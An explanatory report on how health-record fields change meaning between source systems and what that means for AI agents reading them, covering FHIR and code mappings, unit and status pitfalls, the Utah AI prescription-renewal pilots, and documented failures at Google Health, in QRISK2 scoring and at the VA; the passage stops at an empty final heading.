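# AI agents acting on records whose meaning differs between source systems

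## How records move between institutions and reach an AI agent

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital, clinic or other care provider keeps its patients' data, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. Many patients have records in several EHRs because their family doctor and their hospital each bought software separately and set it up in their own way. By 2021, about 96% of American acute-care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified EHRs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum adds that pharmacists still frequently find discrepancies in drug lists when patients move between providers.

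Some discrepancies arise because a record never arrived. Others arise when a record arrives intact but a value means something different in the receiving system than it did in the source system. These are hard to notice because nothing looks broken. Clinical informatics, the study of health data and the software that handles it, has examined these failures for two decades. For most of that time, clinicians usually read the transferred records. AI models now read them too, and a few help decide what happens next.

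### One test result, followed from the analyser

Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are working badly. When a hospital laboratory tests a blood sample for creatinine, an analyser measures the level and sends the number to the laboratory's software, which files it under a short local name such as CREA. Once the laboratory releases the result, it appears in the hospital's EHR, where a doctor might see creatinine at 1.2 mg/dL beside a normal range of 0.7 to 1.3.

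Suppose the patient then goes to a second hospital. The first hospital's interface software copies the stored fields into a message that another system can accept. The second hospital's interface unpacks the message and writes the contents into that hospital's EHR. Often an exchange network or a commercial aggregator between the two repackages the data again.

The bare number 1.2 is useless to the second hospital. Its meaning depends on the fields that travel with it.

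| Part of the record | In this example | What the receiving system learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | CREA locally, 2160-0 in a shared list | Which substance, in which kind of sample |
| Value | 1.2 | The measurement itself |
| Unit | mg/dL | The scale; in µmol/L, which British laboratories use, the same result is about 106 |
| Reference range | 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL | What this laboratory counts as normal |
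| Status | Final | Whether the laboratory stands by the result or has since corrected or withdrawn it |
| Time | When a nurse drew the blood | Whether the result is recent enough to use |
| Source | The first hospital's laboratory | Who made the measurement, and so whom to ask about it |

An interface can drop or alter any of these fields and still deliver the 1.2 intact.

### Codes, mappings and the common standard

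Hospitals cannot exchange results under names like CREA, because another laboratory may use the same name for a urine test. So they use code systems, which are published lists of identifiers for medical concepts. LOINC covers laboratory tests and other observations, RxNorm covers drugs, SNOMED CT covers clinical findings, and ICD covers diagnoses and billing.

LOINC codes are more specific than everyday names for tests. Code 2160-0 means creatinine in serum or plasma (the liquid part of blood), expressed as mass per volume, while 14682-9 means the same thing expressed as moles per volume. Creatinine in urine has its own codes. Someone at the first hospital therefore has to decide which LOINC code CREA corresponds to. The resulting table is a mapping, a table or rule that translates one system's codes, units or categories into another's. The second hospital may need another mapping from LOINC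 to its own list of tests. These tables need updating because laboratories change their analysers and test menus. A wrong entry produces no error message, because the wrong code is also well formed.

Systems also need to agree on the format of the message itself. The current international standard is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), from the standards body Health Level Seven. FHIR represents each fact as a typed item, such as a patient, an observation or a prescription. Items link to one another, and programs can fetch them over the web much as a browser fetches pages. The creatinine result becomes an "Observation" with named fields for the code, value, unit, status and time. Many messages inside hospitals still use an older Health Level Seven format, in which vertical bars separate the fields on each line.

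A program can parse a message if the fields are in the expected places and hold the right type of content, such as a number or a date. Informaticians call this syntactic interoperability. Semantic interoperability also requires the receiving system to connect each field to the same thing in the world that the source system did. If a faulty mapping labels a blood creatinine result with the code for urine creatinine, the message still parses, but the code identifies the wrong test. FHIR goes a long way towards syntactic interoperability. It also provides places to record what the data mean, but the institutions have to fill them in.

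Hospitals have a good deal of freedom in how they represent records in FHIR. The standard has to serve very different hospitals in many countries, so its designers made few fields compulsory. A basic FHIR Observation must have a status and some description of what the laboratory observed. Value, unit, time and reference range are all optional, sometimes for good reason, since a spoiled sample has no value to report. The description can be a LOINC code, a local code, both, or only plain text.

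Countries and projects narrow these choices by writing profiles, which are extra rules added to the standard. The main American profile set, US Core, calls for a LOINC code on laboratory results where a suitable one exists. But many of its rules require only that a system be *able* to send a field, and a hospital that never recorded the information has nothing to send, so two hospitals can conform to the same profile and still deliver noticeably different records for the same test.

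### What an agent adds

An agent here is an AI model that chooses its own steps, calls tools to fetch records and may take actions such as placing an order. An ordinary interface moves fields that an engineer has already chosen, along a route that someone could test beforehand, whereas an agent makes many of those choices while it works.

An AI agent might be asked to check whether a patient can safely continue metformin, a common diabetes drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists creatinine among the results that bear on that decision. The agent might query three hospitals for creatinine, sort the results by date, compare the newest with the older ones and draft a prescription renewal. If it searches by LOINC code, a hospital that filed the result only under CREA returns the same empty reply as it would for a patient who was never tested. Before combining the hospitals'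 results into one series, the agent has to check that the units and sample types match. If it writes a conclusion back into a record, the next reader finds a newly dated entry, perhaps with little trace of the three results behind it.

### Record-reading agents in late 2026

Consumer assistants already combine records from several providers. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on 23 July 2026, after a limited release earlier in the year. Users can connect Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical, the testing company Function Health and the records of supported hospital systems. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that these include hospitals on the EHR products Epic and Oracle Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* explained that the first release reached providers' records through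 an intermediary, b.well. A creatinine result on that route passes through at least one more company's software before it reaches a model.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, as when a medicine stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. It advises them to check important details against the original source. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's record, so when a user tells it that she has stopped a drug, the correction changes only her profile inside ChatGPT. The hospital's list still includes the drug, and the hospital cannot see the corrected profile.

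Permissions have loosened a little since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. Since September, new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. ChatGPT can also use health data when it acts through other connected services, for example to send a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI describes additional safeguards for such sharing, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions.

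OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 1 September a comparable product for hospital clinicians, a connection to Epic that reads the patient's chart. It works within ChatGPT or, in supported deployments, within the chart itself. Clinicians can ask what has changed since the last visit, or whether anyone has altered the medication, and get a summary that cites the supporting entries. The launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and the University of California, San Francisco, whose health system is piloting the integration. OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. That figure covers all the tasks together and has no separate result for records whose meaning differs between systems.

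ChatGPT and Codex connect to Epic over FHIR. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* tells hospitals to enter the FHIR address of their Epic installation, have each user sign in with an individual Epic account, and test with synthetic records before switching to real ones. Such a test shows that the connection works, but it reveals problems with a hospital's local codes only if the synthetic records contain those codes. The connector sends nothing back to the chart, according to MarketScale's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic*, so a clinician still has to place any order based on the AI's summary.

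#### The Utah prescription pilots

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service allowed by a state programme that relaxes rules blocking new technologies. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). Under the state's 12-month agreement with the company, the AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, 2026).

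In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah, a physician must authorise every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) gave this as its reason for refusing the medical licensing board's request to suspend the pilot. Perrone's (2026) Associated Press article, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that in July the company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

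For the next phase, Fierce Healthcare describes checks on a 10% sample of cases, whereas Nonalgorithmic describes a physician reviewing 1,000 requests in each group of medicines after the prescriptions are sent. Under either account, most renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had looked at them.

Other pilots have followed. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a clinician to review its first 250 requests before completion, the next 1,000 afterwards, and random samples every month after that. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Nolla and August AI, and says two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that in October the state authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions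 for acne, though doctors must still review every case.

The records Doctronic's AI can read matter as much as who checks it. In its May memorandum, the state described a full EHR as "a clinical narrative" and a dispensing history from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between American pharmacies and prescribers, as "a fill record". A prescription may still look active in the dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug or changed its dose at a recent visit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nonetheless advised against requiring EHR access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that the company record the reason when they decline.

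The Office argued mainly that pharmacists in most states can already extend a prescription in some circumstances on the dispensing history alone, and that Doctronic's list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The first argument is fair but limited because, according to the memorandum itself, a pharmacist can also draw on a conversation with the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term illness. The second is hard to reconcile with the Office's own proposals, which include having current laboratory values on file before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

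Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97%, at least one of two reviewers found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. According to local reporting relayed by Nonalgorithmic, there were 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI about safety. These figures measure how well the AI judged the information it had. A reviewer who sees only the same fill record cannot tell that another doctor stopped the drug last month unless the patient mentions it.

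## Ways in which the same field can mean different things

A pharmacy's dispensing history may still show a drug as active after a doctor has stopped it, as can happen in the Utah pilots. Both records may be correct, because the pharmacy uses "active" to mean that it can still supply the drug, while the doctor uses it to mean that the patient should be taking it. Someone who confuses the two meanings could renew a drug that the doctor wanted stopped.

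A rough test for whether an entry's meaning differs between systems is to show it to staff who use the source system every day. If they read it correctly but the people or programs receiving it do not, the problem is a difference in meaning. These differences can involve identity, purpose, granularity, status, time, missing data, or unit and scale, and one record can contain several.

### Similar failures with other causes

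Other faults can mislead a reader just as badly but need different fixes. If a nurse types a creatinine of 12 when the analyser measured 1.2, the record is wrong from the start and misleads the nurse's own colleagues as much as anyone at another hospital.

In a wrong-patient error, the value is correct and means what it seems to mean, but it belongs to another patient. A well-documented case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which in October 2020 began replacing its older record system with a commercial one from Cerner, now Oracle Health. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the department. Its deputy inspector general told Congress that the office had published 16 reports on the new system since April 2020, with 70 recommendations (Case, 2024).

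In September 2022, Raymond Sands, a veteran with lung cancer, needed antibiotics. According to Donovan Smith and Butler, in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*, the new health records system showed another veteran's prescription as his, and a pharmacy employee who relied on it told his wife that the drugs were in the post. The parcel was going to Washington state, while Sands's own prescription was waiting at a pharmacy near his home in Ohio. He received antibiotics after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later. The VA classified the delay as "catastrophic". The older system also showed incorrect patient information on clinicians' screens until a national software correction, according to VA OIG (2009).

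Lost messages are a different problem from misinterpreted fields, because the data never reaches the receiving system. Some orders in the VA's new system went to an "unknown queue", where they could stay until staff looked for them. VA OIG found 206 orders there on 16 May 2022, and the VA's health administration had already concluded that the queue had harmed multiple patients.

Citations are a good defence against facts that an AI model invents, since a reader who follows the link finds no such entry. They help much less when the same field means different things in different systems. If a summary cites a D-dimer result of 400 and the reader clicks through, the chart does show 400, and the reader may become more confident in the wrong interpretation.

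### Codes, purposes and levels of detail

A difference of identity occurs when the same code or name stands for one thing in the source system and another in the receiving system. "MS" on a neurology clinic's problem list probably means multiple sclerosis, but on a heart clinic's list it may well mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Staff at each clinic understand their own list, and the ambiguity appears only when someone merges the two.

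Published identifiers remove this ambiguity, but software can still attach the wrong one. The VA's new system sent incorrect drug identifiers to a database that the VA's older system relied on for safety checks, an error that VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traced to Oracle Health's code. Software can also put a drug in the wrong category, even if the drug's name is correct. Donovan Smith and Butler describe a patient whose heart medicine the new software had misclassified. The pharmacy did not refill it, and the patient was hospitalized with an acute worsening of heart failure.

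Differences of purpose are harder to see, because the code may be correct under the rules used to enter it. They arise when the source recorded a value for one use, such as billing, and the receiving system treats it as though a clinician had recorded it for care. Under American coding rules, for example, if a patient leaves hospital after an inpatient stay with a diagnosis of "probable pneumonia", the coder may enter the ICD code for pneumonia as if the diagnosis were established. In an outpatient clinic, the coder must instead code the symptom, such as a cough. The same pneumonia code therefore carries a different degree of certainty depending on where it came from, and the code alone doesn't show where that was. Programs that have shown patients their billing codes as diagnoses have run into this problem.

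Systems can differ in granularity, which is how finely they divide a subject. A source might distinguish type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin, from the more common type 2, while the receiving system has a single category called "diabetes". The transfer then loses an important distinction, because stopping insulin can kill a person with type 1 diabetes within days, while many people with type 2 never take it.

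Mapping from a general term to a more specific one is arguably worse. When the source records only "diabetes" and the receiving system requires a type, the mapping has to choose one, and the result looks more precise than the original record. Under American coding rules, the coder enters type 2 if the record does not name the type. An agent that later finds "type 2 diabetes" in the data cannot tell whether it was a doctor's conclusion or a coder's default unless it also finds the doctor's note.

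### Status and time

A status field indicates what stage a record has reached, and so how to read the rest of it. A reader can misinterpret the record if the same status implies different things in two systems, or if they look at the main value and ignore the status.

FHIR has rules about this, several of which run against ordinary English. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, set out three that matter to AI agents searching charts:

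- A "MedicationRequest" records that someone asked for a drug. It does not show that a nurse gave it or that the patient took it.
- An observation with the status "entered-in-error" is not a negative result. The laboratory has withdrawn the entry, so it is evidence neither for nor against the finding.
- A completed visit has the status "finished". In Release 4 of FHIR, the version they used, "completed" is not a valid status for a visit at all.

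The last rule can mislead any program that turns a user's question into a search. If someone asks about the last completed visit, the agent looks for visits marked "completed" and finds none. Release 5 replaces "finished" with "completed", so the right word depends on which version the hospital has installed. Cuturrufo and colleagues also tested the effect of telling agents the rule.

The status field can reverse the meaning of a vaccination record. If the status is "not-done", the record documents that the patient did *not* get the HPV vaccine on that occasion, even though the vaccine code, date and linked visit make it look like proof of vaccination. Cuturrufo and colleagues built pairs of synthetic charts that differ in this way, with the record's identifier, time and visit unchanged. They caution that their rules for which statuses count as evidence are meant for scoring their test and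 are not universal clinical definitions. A hospital still has to decide, for instance, whether a preliminary laboratory result is good enough to act on.

When the VA sends a veteran to an outside doctor, a "complete" referral can mean that the doctor's findings are on file or only that the appointment took place. Staff normally complete the referral once the doctor's records come back. If the records do not come back, VA policy has staff close the referral administratively and make three requests for them within 90 days. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Eyes Community Care Interoperability Improvements*, this administrative closure also completes the referral, without a medical record. An agent looking for overdue follow-up could therefore reasonably skip every completed referral, including those with missing records.

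The VA's two record systems also differed on which drugs a patient was taking. Healthcare IT News reported in *OIG flags active medication list issues in VA EHR* that drugs doctors had stopped in the new system could still appear in the old one as active and current prescriptions. The entry would look normal to a doctor at a hospital using the old system.

Status problems can also arise within a single system. VA OIG found that the VA's new EHR discontinued medication orders that doctors had written for a future date. Doctors resorted to writing immediate orders, and patients got their medicines late. A doctor who was going to be away had to arrange for recurring orders to be written by colleagues, who might miss one. The case is evidence that software can change an order's status without the doctor's knowledge, a problem that better mappings between hospitals would not have fixed.

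A date or clock time can refer to one event in the source system and be treated as another in the receiving system. A blood test, for example, has at least three times: when the doctor ordered it, when the nurse drew the blood and when the laboratory reported the result. FHIR has one field for the clinically relevant time, usually when the blood was drawn, and another for when the result was released. But an older interface may send only one of these times, with a vague label such as "date".

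Suppose one hospital draws a patient's blood at 8:00, measures a normal potassium level of 4.6 mmol/L, and does not release the result until 13:00. A second hospital draws the patient's blood at 11:00 and reports 6.4 by 11:30, which is high enough to endanger the heart. An agent that sorts by release time puts the normal result last and concludes that the patient has recovered, when the potassium level actually rose dangerously between the two draws.

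Dates can also determine whether a record stays in view. At the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, the first VA hospital to use the new system, drugs prescribed in the old system kept their original dates when they were transferred. The hospital knew of two cases in which such a drug dropped off the active list exactly one year after a doctor prescribed it, according to Healthcare IT News' *Veteran hospitalized after medication dropped from EHR list*. One of the patients spent five days in hospital. VA prescriptions are valid for up to a year, so the date helps show whether the pharmacy may still dispense a drug, though it is a poor guide to whether the patient still needs it.

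### Blanks, zeros and questions nobody asked

An empty allergy list may mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked, that the patient did not know, or that the interface has no place for allergies. A difference of absence arises when an empty field has one of these meanings in the source system but is interpreted as another in the receiving system. For a patient about to receive penicillin, reading "not asked" as "no known allergies" gives false reassurance and hides the need to ask.

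Zeros and defaults are more misleading than blanks because they look like data. A form might store 0 for cigarettes smoked per day until somebody types another number. Staff at the clinic that designed the form may know that 0 usually means nobody filled in the field, but after the record is transferred, it appears to mean that the patient does not smoke.

FHIR has codes for why an observation has no value, including "not asked", "asked but unknown" and "asked but declined". These help only if the source system recorded the reason. Cuturrufo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried their method on de-identified hospital records. The records were valid and included diagnoses, but they had no verification status, the field that shows whether a diagnosis is confirmed, provisional or ruled out. The researchers therefore had to leave out questions about diagnoses.

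An agent can also wrongly conclude that a record does not exist because its search was wrong or incomplete. An empty reply supports the statement "this patient has no such result" only if the search covered the right patient, codes, dates and visit, and the agent read every page of the reply. Cuturrufo and colleagues score the search separately from the answer because an agent can correctly answer "insufficient evidence" even when its search never reached the relevant records.

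### Units, and the mistakes that look normal

Two systems may express the same quantity in different units or on different scales, and the receiving system may apply the wrong one. The danger depends less on the size of the error than on whether the misread number still looks plausible.

A mix-up of units in a blood glucose field is easy to notice. British laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre. A mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams, so 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, and an ordinary fasting result of 5.5 mmol/L is about 99 mg/dL. If an American system read that result as 5.5 mg/dL, the value would be about a tenth of the level at which doctors already consider low blood sugar serious, so anyone reading it would suspect an error in the record.

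The 18-fold difference between mmol/L and mg/dL makes a unit mix-up easier to notice in ordinary blood sugar results than in those of the sickest patients. A patient with 25 mmol/L, about 450 mg/dL, has a very high level and may need insulin. Read as 25 mg/dL, the same number indicates a severe shortage of sugar, which is treated with sugar. Both levels occur in real patients, so the error can't be detected from the number alone.

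A D-dimer test measures a fragment left when the body breaks down a blood clot. In patients whose symptoms make a clot fairly unlikely, a low result allows a doctor to rule one out without a scan. Laboratories report the result in two types of unit. D-dimer units count the mass of the fragment itself, while fibrinogen-equivalent units (FEU) count the mass of the larger protein it came from. Both appear as nanograms per millilitre, so a receiving system that keeps "ng/mL" but drops the unit type loses information needed to interpret the result.

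The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, uses a factor of two, so 500 ng/mL in FEU equals 250 ng/mL in D-dimer units (CAP (2018)). A result of 400 in D-dimer units is then 800 in FEU, which is above the usual cut-off of 500. Some accounts put the ratio nearer 1.7, which would give 680, still above the cut-off. But a reader who mistakes the 400 for an FEU value will think the result is below the cut-off.

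| Result in D-dimer units (ng/mL) | Same result in FEU (ng/mL) | Correct reading | Reading if mistaken for FEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | Below the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
| 400 | 800 | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
| 600 | 1,200 | Above the cut-off | Above the cut-off |

Reading D-dimer units as FEU changes the decision only when the printed number is below the cut-off and the converted number is not, that is, when *x* < *T* ≤ *kx*, where *x* is the printed number, *k* is the conversion factor and *T* is the cut-off. With a factor of 2 and a cut-off of 500, this affects results from 250 to just under 500 in D-dimer units. CAP warns that a hospital could send a patient with a clot home untreated if the result is in this range. Outside it, the reader reaches the right conclusion despite the mistake, which makes the mistake harder to discover. The reverse mistake, reading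 FEU as D-dimer units, is safer but leads to unnecessary scans.

The same D-dimer number can mean different things because laboratories report the test in different units. *D-dimer: simple test, tough problems*, a 2013 paper, found that 33% of laboratories had changed either the type or the magnitude of the unit from what the test's manufacturer recommended. The number of laboratories using the test to exclude clots rose from 1,500 in 2004 to more than 3,500 in 2012. *Variable performance of D-dimer testing by hemostasis laboratories*, a more recent paper, counted up to 28 combinations of unit type and magnitude that laboratories may report.

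The newest figures come from proficiency tests, in which the College sends portions of one sample to many laboratories and compares their results. In *D-Dimer Reporting and Harmonization*, Salazar, Smock and colleagues (2026) analysed the D-dimer rounds from 2020 to 2023 and converted every result for one sample to ng/mL FEU. Laboratories with the same instrument and reagent should have agreed closely, but their results clustered around different averages, as one would expect if some had named the wrong unit or converted wrongly. With one combination of instrument and reagent, most results differed from the certified value by roughly a factor of two.

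That is strong evidence of confusion about units among people who run the test professionally, but it doesn't show how many patients' results were misread. A laboratory might fill in a survey form carelessly and still report its patients' results correctly, and Salazar and colleagues leave open whether the problem extends to clinical reports.

The magnitude of a unit can change as well as its type. *Change to D-Dimer unit of measure* (Krentz, 2015), a notice from a hospital laboratory, announced that results would be reported in mg/L FEU instead of ng/mL FEU from 1 May. The laboratory's analyser already measured in mg/L, but its software had been converting the results to ng/mL until the College required the laboratory to stop. A result that would have been reported as 900 in April was therefore reported as 0.9 in May.

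A doctor who saw 0.9 after a string of results in the hundreds would probably check the unit. A program with the rule "below 500, no clot" would clear the patient without checking the unit, because 0.9 is less than 500. An absurd value is therefore safer than a plausible one only if a person or a plausibility check in the software is there to catch it.

Two incidents in the VA's new system illustrate the difference, although both began as faults within that system. Donovan Smith and Butler describe a nurse who opened the chart of a patient she had seen a week before and found an alert that he was dead. She read further and found a colleague's note that the alert was wrong. In the other incident, a doctor renewed a patient's morphine and later noticed that the prescription was for twice the dose she had entered. The patient had already caught the error because the pills were a different colour.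 The doubled dose did not look impossible on a screen, and an agent could not have seen the pills.

Most differences of identity, purpose, granularity, status, time and absence are hard to detect because the values look ordinary. "Type 2 diabetes", "complete", yesterday's date and an empty allergy list are all normal in a chart, so no range check will flag them. To interpret them correctly, the reader has to know how the source system uses the field.

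## Three documented failures and how they were found

In three cases, the people involved published enough detail to trace a value from the record where it was correct to the screen where it was wrong. A Boston hospital sent billing codes that Google displayed as a patient's illnesses. A faulty mapping in English GPs' software distorted patients' heart-risk scores. The VA's new record system sent wrong drug identifiers to the safety checks at its older hospitals. In the two American cases, someone who knew the facts noticed the error because the result was absurd. These cases are not a fair sample, since a fault that produces only plausible values may never be noticed.

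### Billing codes in Google Health, 2009

In January 2007, a routine shoulder X-ray revealed that Dave deBronkart had advanced kidney cancer. He recovered after treatment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and began writing online as "e-Patient Dave". Google Health, which opened in May 2008, let people keep copies of their medical records in an online account, and Beth Israel had built a connection to it. In early 2009, deBronkart opened the hospital's patient portal, ticked every available box and sent his data to Google Health.

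When Dave deBronkart's records arrived in Google Health, it immediately showed an urgent warning about his low potassium and his blood pressure drug, hydrochlorothiazide. The drug can lower potassium, so the warning would have made sense for a patient whose level was already low. But according to deBronkart's *Imagine someone had been managing your data, and then you looked* (2009), the low reading came from a hospital stay two years earlier, and the entry had arrived without a date.

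The list of conditions that deBronkart saw has 33 entries in the version in his *Testimony before the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics* (2009). He had never had two of the most alarming conditions, an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) and a spread of cancer to the brain or spine. Others had once been true, such as the anxiety that justified a prescription while he was vomiting during cancer treatment. "Migraine headache" referred to an optical migraine, a dazzling pattern in one eye that caused him no pain. Only three entries had dates, and the date for the cancer was four months after the diagnosis.

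The hospital's billing system used these codes to justify charges to an insurer, but Google Health listed them under "Conditions", as if the patient had each disease now. Google (2009) described two ways a code could be acceptable on a bill but wrong as a diagnosis. ICD-9, the version then in use, often had no code for what a patient had, so a doctor or administrator chose one that was "close enough". In other cases the code named a disease the doctor was trying to rule out, and the code stayed on file even if the patient turned out not to have the disease. The outpatient rule was to enter the symptom instead, but evidently not every coder followed it.

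Either practice could explain the false entries for an aneurysm and brain tumours, but nobody established which one did. In his April post, deBronkart wrote that, as far as he knew, the hospital had still not worked out how the entries got into his file.

The codes changed meaning when the hospital sent them to Google as "Diagnoses", and Google's software displayed what it received. Google wrote that both organisations had known the limits of billing data but thought patients would find it a good starting point. John Halamka, the hospital's chief information officer, pointed out in *The Limitations of Administrative Data* (2009) that the insurer Blue Cross of Massachusetts and, in a few pilot states, the federal Medicare programme also shared billing data with patients through Google Health.

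The connection had been open for less than a year when deBronkart used it. Gilles Frydman, who had founded an online network for cancer patients, commented on Halamka's post that the hospital had first offered the connection to 5,000 people, and asked how many had accepted. Halamka didn't give a number there. Another commenter, who claimed long experience with ICD-9, doubted that deBronkart's data were unusual, writing, "What's unusual is that he noticed and he complained." DeBronkart was well placed to notice and complain because he had followed his own illness closely and analysed marketing data for a living.

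The Boston Globe put the story on its front page on 13 April 2009. Four days later, in *Lessons Learned from e-Patient Dave* (2009), Halamka wrote that billing data was unreliable as clinical history and that sharing it with patients had been a mistake. The hospital stopped sending ICD-9 codes from its billing systems and instead sent the problem list, where the patient's own doctors keep a summary of illnesses. It also planned to change the label on the upload screen from "Diagnoses" to "Problem List". Halamka reported in the comments that he had tested the change on his own record.

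Because Google's educational articles depended on billing codes, Halamka expected patients to lose some features after the repair, until the hospital could map its doctors' wording to SNOMED CT. He also acknowledged that the problem list helps only if clinicians keep it current. Danny Sands, deBronkart's doctor, had done so, but not every doctor does.

Some people thought the hospital should have kept the codes and labelled them better. Gunther Eysenbach, a doctor who organised a conference on online medicine, suggested leaving them visible with a warning and letting patients correct them, since researchers use the same codes. deBronkart replied that he wanted to see his billing records, because insurers could use errors in them against him, but didn't want anyone to mistake them for his medical history. In June he asked the federal advisory committee to support patients' access to insurance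 claims as well as clinical data.

No one reported that a doctor had acted on the false list, so the known consequences are a false drug warning and a lot of confusion. The lack of a steroid warning may have been more dangerous. deBronkart had to avoid steroids because they could interfere with the immune treatment that had saved his life, but the allergy data that reached Google did not mention this. He had written "no steroids" on the hospital's forms at many visits, but apparently nobody had entered it into the system, so removing the billing codes could not fix the omission.

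### The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, 2009 to 2016

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. English general practitioners (GPs) used it to help decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They could run it on a website or inside their record software. The software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, an EHR that about 2,600 practices used.

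SystmOne could fill in the calculator's form from the patient's record, but this required translating codes. British GPs recorded illnesses in Read codes, which had more than one version. QRISK2 used Read 2, whereas SystmOne used a later version called CTV3. According to TPP's statement in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool already lacked some clinical codes before its integration into SystmOne, and errors in the mapping between Read 2 and CTV3 then made the problem worse.

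A code could therefore be correct in the patient's record but mean something else, or nothing, in the calculator. For example, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the QRISK2 score. If a GP has recorded it but the mapping leaves out that code, the calculator treats the patient as not having the condition and the score is too low. The score is too high if the mapping links a harmless code to a risk factor.

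A GP who cleared the form and ticked "atrial fibrillation" by hand got the right answer, because no code had to be mapped. The errors did not affect the online version either, according to Geddes in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to practices that the magazine Pulse reprinted. The formula was sound, so anyone who tested it by typing in invented patients would have found nothing wrong. The errors also affected searches in which a practice used QRISK2 scores to pick out patients from its records.

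Scores from as far back as 2009 may have been wrong. TPP identified the errors in April 2016, though Geddes did not explain how the company found them. They could have gone unnoticed for seven years because a score of 8% looks as reasonable as one of 12%, and one patient's outcome cannot prove a score wrong. For example, a heart attack in a patient with a score of 5% is not evidence of a fault, because about one in 20 such patients are expected to have a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

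TPP asked GPs to stop using the built-in calculator and disabled it during the investigation. It then worked on new mappings with help from the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which handled national health data, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the regulator investigating the fault. GPs could use the calculator again after a new validation, and MHRA (2016) had confirmed the repair by 9 June.

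That left the old scores. TPP produced reports that recalculated them, and NHS England's clinical directors told practices which patients to review first.

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or any score if the patient has a condition that calls for a statin regardless |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
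| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

Most of these patients might have missed a treatment, while those in the third row might have been taking one they did not need. The consequences also depended on when the GP used the calculator, because in 2014 NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, lowered the threshold for statins from 20% to 10%. A patient with a true risk of 15% and a faulty score of 8% would have been below the threshold on either figure in 2013, but in 2015 would not have been offered a statin because of the error.

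Comparing old and new scores could not isolate the effect of the mapping. TPP's reports used each patient's latest data, so someone who was 58 at the first calculation and 64 at the second might have moved up a category through age alone. For people already taking statins, the drug had lowered the cholesterol level used in the formula, so nobody could tell what their correct untreated score would have been. The clinical directors suggested that these patients could stay on the statin, or try stopping it and repeat the score every year.

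TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 for each practice. NHS England also gave 100 as the number of patients an average practice might need to review, so TPP's total may be an estimate of patients needing review rather than of everyone who had received a wrong score. GPs could do most of the reviews at a desk, and TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need another appointment. The Information Centre said it would trace patients who had since moved to practices with other software and send their new GPs both scores.

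The MHRA judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low. This fits with NHS England's tests, in which the average gap between the original and new scores was relatively small. But an average is little help in judging the effect on patients close to a threshold, for whom a small error changes the decision, as with D-dimer results near the cut-off. Neither body reported how many patients had a heart attack or stroke after missing a statin. That number would be hard to interpret, because statins reduce the risk without removing it, so nobody could attribute an individual heart attack to the calculator.

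### Drug identifiers at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 2020 to 2023

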